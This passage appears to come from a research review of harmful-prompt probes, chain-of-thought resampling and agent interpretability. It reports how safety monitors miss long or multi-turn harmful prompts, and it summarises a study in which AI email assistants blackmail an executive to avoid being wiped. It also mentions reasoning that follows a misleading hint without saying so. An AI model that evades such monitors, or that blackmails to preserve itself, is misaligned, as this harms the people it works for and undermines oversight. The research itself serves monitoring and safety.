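| Detector | Short harmful, missed | Long harmful, missed | Long harmless, flagged | Multi-turn harmful, missed | Multi-turn harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Maximum of moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
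| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 3.28 |
| MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 | 30.50 | 3.28 |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 4.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 13.51 | 19.67 |

On short inputs, the detectors missed between 8.58% and 15.31% of harmful prompts, and these results don't predict how differently they behaved on long ones. The probes in the first two rows learn their token scores in the same way and differ only in how they combine the scores and in the threshold. One missed nearly every long harmful prompt, while the other caught nearly all of them but flagged about one harmless prompt in seven.

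### Why averages miss and maximums over-flag

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 3 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a mean above 0. The mean is then

$$\frac{3 \cdot 100 - (n - 100)}{n} = \frac{400}{n} - 1,$$

which is positive only if the prompt has fewer than 400 tokens. At 900,000 tokens it is −0.9996, while a harmless prompt scores −1. A lower threshold could separate the two in principle, but ordinary variation between prompts would swamp a difference of 0.0004.

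Attention delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each token of the request gets 148 times the weight of each token outside it, the request has 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and under 2% in one of 900,000. Each request token would need about 9,000 times the weight of an outside token for the request to keep half the total in the longer prompt. Training on long prompts can teach a probe such a large ratio, which is consistent with the drop in the miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%. But the activations for long prompts don't all fit in the processors' memory at once, and training cost 22 times as much.

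Using the maximum token score avoids diluting the request, but false alarms become more likely as the input gets longer, as they did for documents flagged on a single token. If harmless scores are independent and normally distributed, keeping the false alarm rate at 3% means raising the threshold from about 4 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 tokens to about 5.4 for 900,000. The detector then misses any request whose highest score falls between those two thresholds.

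MultiMax flagged 0.3% of the short harmless prompts and 7.76% of the long ones, which Kramár and colleagues built from the same kind of coding requests. If each long prompt behaved like 900 independent short ones, MultiMax would have flagged about 93% of them, so its false alarms were far from independent. The increase was still large enough to matter for a company screening ordinary users.

The selected probe avoids dilution because it divides by the weights inside one window only:

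$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{y}_j}\, v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{y}_j}},$$

where $\mathbf{y}_j$ is the transformed activation and $v_j$ the token's score. The length $n$ doesn't appear, so a request gets the same window score in a prompt of any length, provided its activations stay the same. The maximum over windows still gives long prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm, but averaging suppresses many isolated high scores. It doesn't suppress all of them, since one token can receive most of the weight in its window.

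He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to make isolated scores count for less. They argue that softmax and maximum rules let a few technical words decide, which causes false alarms on harmless discussions between experts. Their rule averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest windows:

$$z = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top 8}} \bar{z}_t, \qquad \bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

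At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the full method caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. But the formula requires less agreement than it seems to, because the windows overlap. One extreme token falls into 16 windows and can account for all eight that the formula uses. He and colleagues also add a training penalty for uneven scores in harmless texts, which may explain some of the gain.

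High catch rates on long prompts can also be misleading. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads caught all the long harmful prompts, but it also flagged 82.14% of the harmless ones, so the surrounding code alone would probably have caused it to flag most of the harmful prompts. The selected probe's false alarm rate was 1.23%, so the surrounding code can explain very few of its catches.

The general pattern seems robust. When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds with less weight on missed attacks, the mean probe missed every long harmful prompt, the attention probe missed 92.21% and the selected probe missed 9.96%. The ranking of the better probes is less certain, because their results varied considerably between training runs. Attention probes were among the best in 12 public classification tasks where length did not change, as McKenzie and colleagues had found. A rule's performance at one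 length is therefore poor evidence of its performance at another.

### Properties that no single token shows

In the long prompts, a short passage contains the whole harmful request. The multi-turn conversations are harder, because they start with harmless or ambiguous questions and become malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them, three times its miss rate on short prompts. The maximum of the moving average missed only 5.41% but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations. Gemini missed about half as many as the selected probe but raised more false alarms.

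These results are weaker evidence about the rules than the long-prompt results. The training data contained only 41 malicious multi-turn conversations. The percentages for harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had 61 of them. If so, the attention probe's 3.28% and the selected probe's 11.48% differ by five conversations.

A rule that combines token scores can detect harmful multi-turn conversations because attention has already carried information from earlier turns into later tokens. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that harmful conversations were generally harder to distinguish from harmless ones when they kept only the current message. A high score on a late token may therefore reflect something said much earlier, and highlighting that token would then direct an investigator to the wrong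 part of the conversation.

Some joint properties defeat any sum of separate scores. Suppose a detector has to judge two scenarios under two rules, where each rule forbids only one scenario, and a different one. If its score is $a_r + b_s$ for rule $r$ and scenario $s$, then

$$(a_1 + b_1) + (a_2 + b_2) = (a_1 + b_2) + (a_2 + b_1).$$

The two violations would have to score above the threshold and the two permitted cases below it, which is impossible because the two pairs have the same total score. A detector can pass this test only if it represents the combination of rule and scenario.

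Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a benchmark on this principle, and none of the fast detectors they tried solved it reliably. In one of their examples, a detector correctly flags a company that kept personal data for 400 days when the rule allows 90, but it still flags the company after the rule is deleted. Another result came from a detector that located the relevant clause over 90% of the time, yet its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced the clause with a permissive one. Their own probe reads the last token, where attention could have combined the rule and the scenario, but it also failed. Their main experiments with the probe used a model with only a billion parameters, so a larger model might represent the combination better. Language models that reasoned step by step solved the benchmark.

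Another idea is to track how the activations change between turns. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, let $\mathbf{a}_k$ be the activation after turn $k$ and add up the changes along a learned direction $\mathbf{w}$:

$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} (\mathbf{a}_k - \mathbf{a}_{k-1})^\top \mathbf{w} = (\mathbf{a}_t - \mathbf{a}_0)^\top \mathbf{w}.$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the first and current activations, regardless of the path between them. In effect, the method is a last-token rule with a starting point subtracted. It can still detect gradual escalation, but only if the current activation retains the relevant history.

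### Why a correct verdict doesn't explain the model's behaviour

Even a perfect detector would not explain why the model responded as it did. A probe may correctly flag a prompt that Gemini then refuses to answer, but the refusal could depend on other information in the activations. The formulas in this section explain how the probe classifies prompts, but the probe is separate from the model, and people trained it on labels they chose.

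In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared activation directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with directions for changing them. Different directions worked best for the two tasks in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Detection improves when a probe gives less weight to directions in which examples vary for unrelated reasons, while steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference between the average activations of the two groups of examples.

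A direction can also predict behaviour without influencing it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines directions that predict whether a model will abandon its answer. Removing a direction with a statistically significant score of 0.632, or one that scored 0.710, had no effect on behaviour. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points.

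Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems. Probes distinguished corrupted from clean problems almost perfectly, with scores above 0.98, but scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting whether an error would spoil the final answer. The low scores are partly because the researchers had trained the probes to detect errors, not their consequences. The models also solved fewer than a third of the clean problems, which left few correct answers to spoil. But when the researchers had the models regenerate the corrupted step, the share of problems the probes flagged fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, without a matching rise in accuracy.

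## Resampling experiments on steps of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer a question. People can read this text one sentence at a time. A sentence can be clear and still have no effect on the answer, even though the text often looks like an explanation of that answer.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) use *resampling* to measure how a sentence affects a model's chance of reaching its final answer. They cut the text at that sentence and have the model write the rest again many times. In one example, a long solution to a geometry problem, one sentence mentions a possible error in the problem setup and a later one mentions a possible error in the coordinates of point A. Both look like routine checks, but the first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final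 answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

### How resampling works

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so one beginning can lead to many endings. To measure the effect of a sentence $S_i$, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Keep only the text before $S_i$ and have the model continue from there, say 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence in place of $S_i$ and ends with an answer.
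2. Keep the text up to and including $S_i$, and generate another 100 continuations.
3. Discard any continuation from the first set whose new sentence means nearly the same as $S_i$.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, make the comparison with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

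where $p(a)$ is the share of continuations without $S_i$ that end in answer $a$, and $q(a)$ is the share with it. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. It ignores direction, as Du and colleagues point out. If there are only two possible answers, a sentence that raises the share of correct ones from 50% to 90% gets the same score as one that lowers it to 10%.

Du and colleagues instead take the share of continuations that reach a chosen answer when sampled from just after the sentence, and subtract the share when sampled from just before it. They skip step 3, so a sentence the model would almost always write scores near zero even if the answer depends on it.

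Deleting a sentence leaves the later text in place, while resampling lets it change. If the deleted sentence worked out that 6 × 16 = 96 and the next one uses 96, the result is still there and the answer probably won't change. Resampling also keeps the text close to what the model would normally write, whereas a text with a sentence missing may be unlike anything the model produces.

### Which sentences matter most

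Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. From 1,000 problems in the MATH collection, they chose ten that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. The team generated 100 continuations at each sentence and analysed the sentences that came before the model had settled on an answer.

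In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of correct answers falls over the next few sentences, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

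Across all the solutions, the sentences with the largest effects usually made a plan or expressed doubt, sometimes by retracting an earlier step. Calculations had smaller effects, although they ranked first under the forced-answer method. A plan often determines which calculations follow, so resampling attributes much of their effect to the plan. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern on the same problems.

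Two further measures use the model's attention. The first is how much attention a sentence gets from later sentences through what Bogdan and colleagues call *receiver heads*, which are attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. The second is how much the model's token predictions change in each later sentence when all attention to the earlier sentence is blocked.

To compare the three methods, the team used a version of resampling that measures a sentence's effect on later sentences instead of on the answer. Resampling agreed weakly with the other two methods. Its correlation was 0.22 with the receiver-head scores and 0.20 with the attention-blocking scores, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation with the attention-blocking scores rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

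Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the measures capture different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. The correlations were positive in at least 18 of the 20 solutions, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But with correlations of this size, the measures will often give high scores to different sentences. Self-checking sentences, for example, received a lot of attention from the receiver heads but had little effect on the answer.

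Du and colleagues' results from small Qwen3 models support only part of this ranking. In correct solutions by the 1.7-billion-parameter model, expressions of doubt were again among the sentences most likely to matter, but calculations were too when the model ran in its reasoning mode.

### Ideas that come back in other words

A model could write many different chains of thought for the same prompt. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single one is therefore a poor basis for an explanation. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some of the resulting texts contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" and end in blackmail. A reader would naturally conclude that self-preservation motivated the blackmail.

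Ordinary resampling gave all types of sentence similar importance scores, partly because a removed idea can return later in other words, so removing it appears to have little effect. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again wherever the idea came back, and they call the number of rounds until it stopped reappearing its *resilience*. They then recalculated each sentence's importance using only continuations in which its idea never returned.

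Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other type. Removing them produced a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Sentences that planned what to do had larger effects.

The method partly guarantees the result for plans, because blackmail is unlikely almost by definition if nothing resembling a plan to threaten the executive appears anywhere in the rest of the text. The result for self-preservation is more informative, but the emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt, so the threat of shutdown could still influence the model even if it writes no sentence about survival. Macar and colleagues also say that their evidence isn't definitive, because the method doesn't examine the model's internals.

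They also tested the common practice of inserting handwritten sentences into a chain of thought. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern barely changed the outcome. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail. An idea may therefore matter even if a handwritten sentence expressing it has no effect. The difference may depend on the subject, since in mathematics the model ignored 9% of the handwritten sentences and 32% of its own.

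Sometimes many sentences together have a large influence, though no single one does. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and chose chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A list of the most important sentences would explain little here, just as a list of tokens explains little about the mildly hostile document B.

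### When either of two sentences is enough

An invented example with round numbers shows how redundancy can hide a large effect. Suppose a solution contains sentence A, which finds the answer by algebra, and later sentence B, which finds it by trying small cases. The share of correct answers depends on which of them the text contains:

| Sentences in the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90% |
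| A only | 90% |
| B only | 90% |
| Neither | 20% |

Suppose also that without A, the model still writes B in 95% of continuations. Resampling A then gives 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5% correct answers, compared with 90% when A stays. With 100 continuations on each side, sampling noise can easily produce a gap of that size. Resampling B while A stays doesn't change the share of correct answers. Both sentences therefore score about zero, even though removing both lowers that share by 70 percentage points.

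The interaction is 90 − 90 − 90 + 20 = −70 points, as under the OR rule. The resilience method wouldn't reveal it, because that method tests whether the same idea returns, and trying small cases is a different idea from algebra.

Real chains of thought contain a lot of redundancy. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), more than 90% of steps can be deleted one at a time without changing the answer, for four models at every level of difficulty tested. Deleting all those steps together could still remove every route to the answer, so the result doesn't mean that 90% of the text is useless. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports the size of the minimal core, a reduced set of steps that still supports the answer. With a standard prompt, the core contained 54% of the steps, and 66% on hard problems.

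Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found that in five models a small core of a solution's steps was enough to reach the answer. They cut each solution off at the point where the model could already give the correct answer, then removed steps one at a time, as long as the rest still led to that answer and remained plausible text for the model. The cores contained 18% to 31% of the steps on average. Removing steps in random order left only slightly more, 22% to 33%. This suggests that a solution often contains several small sets of steps that are each enough, so a core shows one way to support the answer, not necessarily the way the model used.

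Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to detect redundant steps with two tests. They alter the numbers in a step and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes. In the invented example, altering B doesn't change the model's confidence while A is intact, but changes it by 70 points once A is altered, so B scores 35.

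However, B would also score 35 if the model needed both sentences, because the two effects would then be 70 and 0. Like the Shapley value, the average therefore can't distinguish AND from OR, but the two separate effects can.

On MATH problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Some may be more useful than their scores indicate, because the test forces an answer right after each step, and forced answers did not reveal the importance of sentence 13 in the base-16 problem.

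### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Resampling takes a lot of computation, so it would help if a person or another model could find the important steps by reading. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could do this. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points, and estimated that chance from 50 continuations per step. In the main test, on solutions by the 1.7-billion-parameter model without its reasoning mode, 1.8% of steps were consequential.

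The best reader without special training reached only about a ninth of the maximum score that noise in the labels allowed. Du and colleagues then trained readers on labelled solutions and looked at the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest. For the stronger readers, 55% to 60% of those steps in wrong solutions were consequential, close to the limit set by noise. In correct solutions the figure was only 8% to 16%, against a limit of about 72%. Wrong solutions may be easier because the step that states the answer is often the consequential one.

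Nikankin and colleagues found a similar gap between what text and activations reveal. Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell important steps from removable ones at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on the activations at each step were right at least 80% of the time, before the model had written later steps. The team used the model's gradients to help label the steps, which might favour the probes. The result still suggests that the activations contain information about a step's importance that is hard to get from its wording.

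### Groups of sentences and the limits of resampling

Resampling passes the intervention test for the claim that writing a particular sentence, instead of something else, changes the distribution of answers by a measured amount. It doesn't show how the model uses the sentence. For example, "Wait, let me check that" might change the distribution because of what it means, or because the word "Wait" tends to precede a correction. Step-level SAEs don't show which explanation is right either, because they describe a step's text rather than how the model uses it.

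The method also works only when answers vary. If all 100 continuations reach the same answer whatever the sentence, every sentence scores zero, including those that state a necessary calculation. Du and colleagues found that the share of solutions likely to be correct from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61% when the smallest model used its reasoning mode. Resampling therefore reveals most about problems that a model solves only some of the time, and a sentence's score on such a problem may not apply to easier ones.

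Testing groups of sentences would expose redundancy, but the number of continuations needed rises quickly. Testing each sentence of a 144-sentence solution alone takes about 14,400 continuations. Testing its 10,296 pairs would take over a million, and there are nearly half a million triples. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) offers an approach that needs less computation. It fits a causal model of how the steps depend on one another and can use the results of removing several at once. Such a model can estimate the effects of untested combinations, but the estimates are only as good as its assumptions about interactions. When researchers rerun an agent's task after correcting one step, each continuation may also have to repeat the tool calls that follow.

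## Looking inside a language-model agent across a trajectory

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to learn how it uses what it has written, but they developed most of their methods on short prompts with one-word answers. In an agent's run, every step begins from a context that the agent's earlier actions and the outside world have changed.

### Three assumptions about model internals

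In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue that agents break the assumptions behind these methods. The paper reworks a draft from May in which Aghzal and colleagues set out three such assumptions.

*Localizability* means that a few components and input positions within one step account for a behaviour. It holds for subject-verb agreement, where a researcher can change "keys" to "key" in "The keys to the cabinet are" and see which parts of the model respond. But a web agent's choice may depend on the task, the page and its own earlier actions together, so nobody knows in advance which words to change.

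Activation patching, a standard method, depends on *stationarity*, which means that inputs stay comparable. The researcher runs a model on two nearly identical prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match. This works when both prompts ask the same question, one about the Eiffel Tower and the other about the Colosseum. Two steps of an agent's run differ in page, history and length, so a copied activation would reflect many differences at once. The meaning of a direction can shift too. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes cases where a model represents a statement as factual early in a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points.

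The *closed-system assumption* is that an agent's behaviour can be explained without considering its environment. A web agent might perform identical computations before and after a website's update but succeed only before it, and the cause of that difference would not be found in the agent's activations.

The November version no longer lists the closed-system assumption, although an appendix still notes that the model and its environment jointly determine failures. The case study in both versions couldn't have tested that assumption, because it counts an action as wrong before the website responds.

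### A web agent that names missing elements

The agent in the case study was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, working on live websites. It had up to ten steps per task. At each step, it received the task, a summary of the page, a few of its own earlier steps and a list of available actions, and was told to choose from the list. Aghzal and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it isn't on the list. The model hallucinated 32.6% of its 2,071 actions across 300 episodes.

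For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a field called "Search make, model, or keyword". The list of actions provided had no such field, but it did include a link called "Shop". The May draft says the page had no matching element, while the November version says only that the element wasn't among the actions provided. The November wording is safer because a list can omit something that is on the page. A miscopied name would also count as hallucinated under this definition.

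To look for components responsible for the hallucinations, the team amplified each layer's MLP tenfold, one at a time, and added noise to each attention head. Most of these changes had little effect on valid actions. The hallucinations they did cause looked unlike natural ones. One valid name turned into "VAR-" followed by a long string of digits, whereas natural hallucinations are usually well-formed names of things a website might have.

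They then tried more than 40 combinations of heads and MLPs. The best one tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and turned 2.4% of the valid ones into hallucinations. Valid actions are about twice as common, so the overall hallucination rate would fall only from 32.6% to about 31.3%.

The two versions give different figures for one of the other combinations, which also amplifies the heads in layer 27. The share of valid actions it breaks is 27.6% in the November version and 21.7% in the May draft. The May figure looks like the net loss copied by mistake, because the detailed results in both versions give 27.58% broken and 5.87% fixed, a net loss of 21.71 points.

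Adding noise to parts of the prompt only partly identified which part was responsible. When the model had written "Search", the probability of that word was 0.33 after noise in the action list and 0.67 after noise in the task description. The model therefore seems to use the list even when it writes something that isn't there, but this doesn't show which property of the list misleads it. The list is also much longer than the task description, so noise there damages more of the prompt.

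The November version adds that the source of the agent's choice varies between steps. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element. Adding noise to the action list in those steps didn't change its choice, because it could copy the element's name from its history. This is the OR rule again, since either source is enough. Adding noise to both sources at once should reveal the dependence, so the difficulty isn't specific to agents.

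To test stationarity, Aghzal and colleagues removed the action the model had chosen from the list and ran the step again. The model hallucinated in 38% of these cases and otherwise chose another valid action. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same element only 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words. The researchers conclude that the runs are no longer comparable. This is fair for later steps, but at the altered step the two prompts differ by only one list entry, which is close to what activation patching needs. The 38% of cases where the model hallucinated could therefore help explain that one choice, but not the rest of the run.

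### A probe and a steering direction

Probes worked much better than the search for components. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, reached an AUC of 0.80 on episodes held out from training. *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability here that a random hallucinated action scores higher than a random valid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.80 is useful but not very reliable. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flags 10% of valid actions catches only about 46% of hallucinated ones.

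The team also turned the weights of such probes into steering directions. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be a probe's weights and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ the standard deviation of each entry of the activation. Steering changes the activation $\mathbf{h}$ to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \hat{\mathbf{v}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{v}} = -\frac{\mathbf{w}/\boldsymbol{\sigma}}{\lVert \mathbf{w}/\boldsymbol{\sigma} \rVert},$$

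which moves it towards the side that the probe classifies as valid, by an amount $\alpha$. The table compares the best result at each position with the best change to components. The *selector* is the text that tells the browser which element to use.

| Change | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of heads and MLPs | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
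| Steering at the start of the selector | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steering at the element's name inside the selector | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Steering at the start of the selector, list reformatted | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The 85% figure and the AUC of 0.80 come from different positions. By the start of the selector, the model has already written a sentence of reasoning and the type of action. A probe at that position does well even on activations from the first layer, which suggests that it partly relies on cues in that text.

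For the last row, the team kept the same steering direction but changed the action list from JSON, a data format for programs, to a numbered list. They conclude that the direction mixes information about hallucination with information about the format. The percentages are consistent with small test sets, with 35 of 41 hallucinated actions fixed in the original format and 18 of 31 in the new one. The drop is probably real but could be anywhere from about 7 to 48 percentage points. Much of the effect carries over to the new format, since 58% is still more than six times what the best change to components achieved.

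### Is the decision local after all?

Changing one direction, in one layer, at one position fixes 85% of the errors, which makes the decision look more local than Aghzal and colleagues argue. They reply in a footnote that the result confirms a causal role at that position but leaves unclear which components or properties of the input drive the effect.

Both views can be right, because many components spread across the model may contribute to the same direction. Suppose 100 components each add 0.1 along that direction, and the model hallucinates whenever the total exceeds 5. Switching off one component lowers the total from 10 to 9.9, and switching off ten lowers it to 9, so the model still hallucinates either way. Steering by −6 along the direction lowers the total to 4 and fixes the action.

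The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that no single component is responsible than for the broader claim that localizability breaks down. The paper doesn't report a more direct test, which would measure how much each head and MLP contributes to the steering direction and then remove the largest contributors together. Steering might also correct an action without reversing the original cause, for instance by making the model more likely to copy whatever is on the list.

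All these results come from one model and one task, as Aghzal and colleagues acknowledged in a limitations section of the May draft that the November version omits. The experiments mostly concern the choice of one element at one step, so they provide little evidence about plans that go wrong gradually, although the May draft presented the error as an example of failures that develop over a trajectory.

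Work on tool calls, which are also single-step decisions, suggests that other models have usable directions too. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) covers eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. It represents each tool by the average activation over a few example requests, then steers along the difference between two tools' averages. This switched the model's call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of held-out tool pairs, depending on the model, but worked less reliably with real software interfaces. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) similarly finds that activations predict whether a model will call a tool at all, and that steering can reverse the choice.

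### Labelling every step of a run

To study a whole run, researchers need to know which steps helped, but a task often provides only one score at the end. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) scores each step by a kind of resampling. The agent continues from that step several times, and the step's reward $r$ is the average final score.

They turn rewards into labels with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that limits how often a label is wrong. It compares $r$ with the rewards of $n_s$ successful steps and $n_f$ failing steps from a separate calibration set:

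$$p_s = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{successful steps with reward} \le r\}}{1 + n_s}, \qquad p_f = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{failing steps with reward} \ge r\}}{1 + n_f}.$$

A step counts as successful if $p_s$ is at least 0.1 and $p_f$ is below 0.1, and as failing if the reverse is true. Suppose there are 99 calibration steps of each kind and a new step has a reward of 0.3. If 4 of the successful steps had rewards that low and 60 of the failing steps had rewards that high, then $p_s = 0.05$ and $p_f = 0.61$, so the step counts as failing. The method mislabels at most 10% of successful steps as failing, provided new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps.

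The agent was Llama-2-7B, an older model that the team had fine-tuned on expert runs in two text-based environments, ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). The team trained a separate probe for each layer and step number, and reported accuracy for four layers at steps 2 to 10. Accuracy was 83% to 100% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 73% to 100% on new ones (apart from one result of 50%), and 60% to 95% in ALFWorld. Kaur and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld is harder because it gives no credit for partial progress, which makes the step rewards less precise.

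The high accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. Steps that resemble both groups or neither get no label, so the accuracies cover only the clear cases. All 36 accuracies for ALFWorld are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases at each step. A probe that gets 15 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

Steering along the directions that predict success had a much smaller effect than the probe results might suggest. Pushing the activations towards success at step 3 improved accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1%. Sampling several runs and keeping the best improved it by 2.8%, and two forms of further training improved it by 4.2% and 6.8%. Kaur and colleagues call the steering results preliminary.

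The probes may also detect something that is plain from the text. In one failed run, the agent behaved as if it had a thermometer it had never picked up, and someone reading the transcript could notice this. The paper doesn't compare the probes with such a reader. Anthropic made a similar comparison in a different setting, where AI agents had to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

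### Features in robot policies

The environment is harder to ignore with a robot, because each movement changes what the camera shows next. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. They ran it 50 times on each of ten simulated household tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. They trained an SAE on its activations, averaged each feature over the latest 40 steps, and used a simple classifier to predict whether the run would fail.

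The AUC was 0.81 with SAE features and 0.80 with the raw activations, so the SAE preserved the predictive information. But a warning may come too late to help, so Rogers and colleagues restored the simulator to various moments in failed runs and let the model continue four times from each. They defined the *point of no return* as the first tested moment for which no continuation succeeded from that moment or any later one. Before that point, the AUC with SAE features was 0.71. The table shows the results for three alarm thresholds.

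| Predicted chance of failure that triggers an alarm | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Some of this performance may come from recognising the task. Success rates ranged from 12% to 80% between tasks, and ranking all 500 runs by their task's success rate alone would give an AUC of 0.70, a baseline Rogers and colleagues don't report. The same problem affects individual features. For three of the five features most strongly linked to failure, the 30 runs with the highest activation all came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, which the robot failed 88% of the time.

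Feature 480 is more informative. The 30 runs in which it was most active came from four tasks, and 29 of those runs failed. Its activation peaked when the gripper stayed almost still near an object. This looks like a failure in progress, but the feature may only be responding to the sight of a stalled arm. Rogers and colleagues regard such features as markers of success or failure, not causes.

Switching features off is a better test of whether they matter. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) chose features whose activity changed at key moments in a movement, such as a grasp. Switching off one such feature at a time lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while switching off random features made almost no difference. In another robot model, $\pi_{0.5}$, amplifying one feature made the robot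 lift a bowl about 6 cm higher, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 trials.

These features clearly influence behaviour, but they may not explain particular failures. Switching them off did nearly as much harm on other tasks as on the tasks the team had selected them for, so they probably support movement in general. Even if a robot fails when a feature is switched off, its ordinary failures may have a different cause.

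Jin and colleagues also show how the environment can magnify a small error. They replaced OpenVLA's activations in a middle layer with an SAE's reconstruction that captured 99.9% of the variance, and the success rate fell from 68% to zero. The small reconstruction errors changed the model's movement commands, and most failed runs ended with the robot almost motionless. Because the camera view then stopped changing, the model kept the robot still. With the same kind of replacement, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded at least 95% of the time. How closely a reconstruction matches the activations at each step can therefore be a very poor guide to its effect on the whole run.

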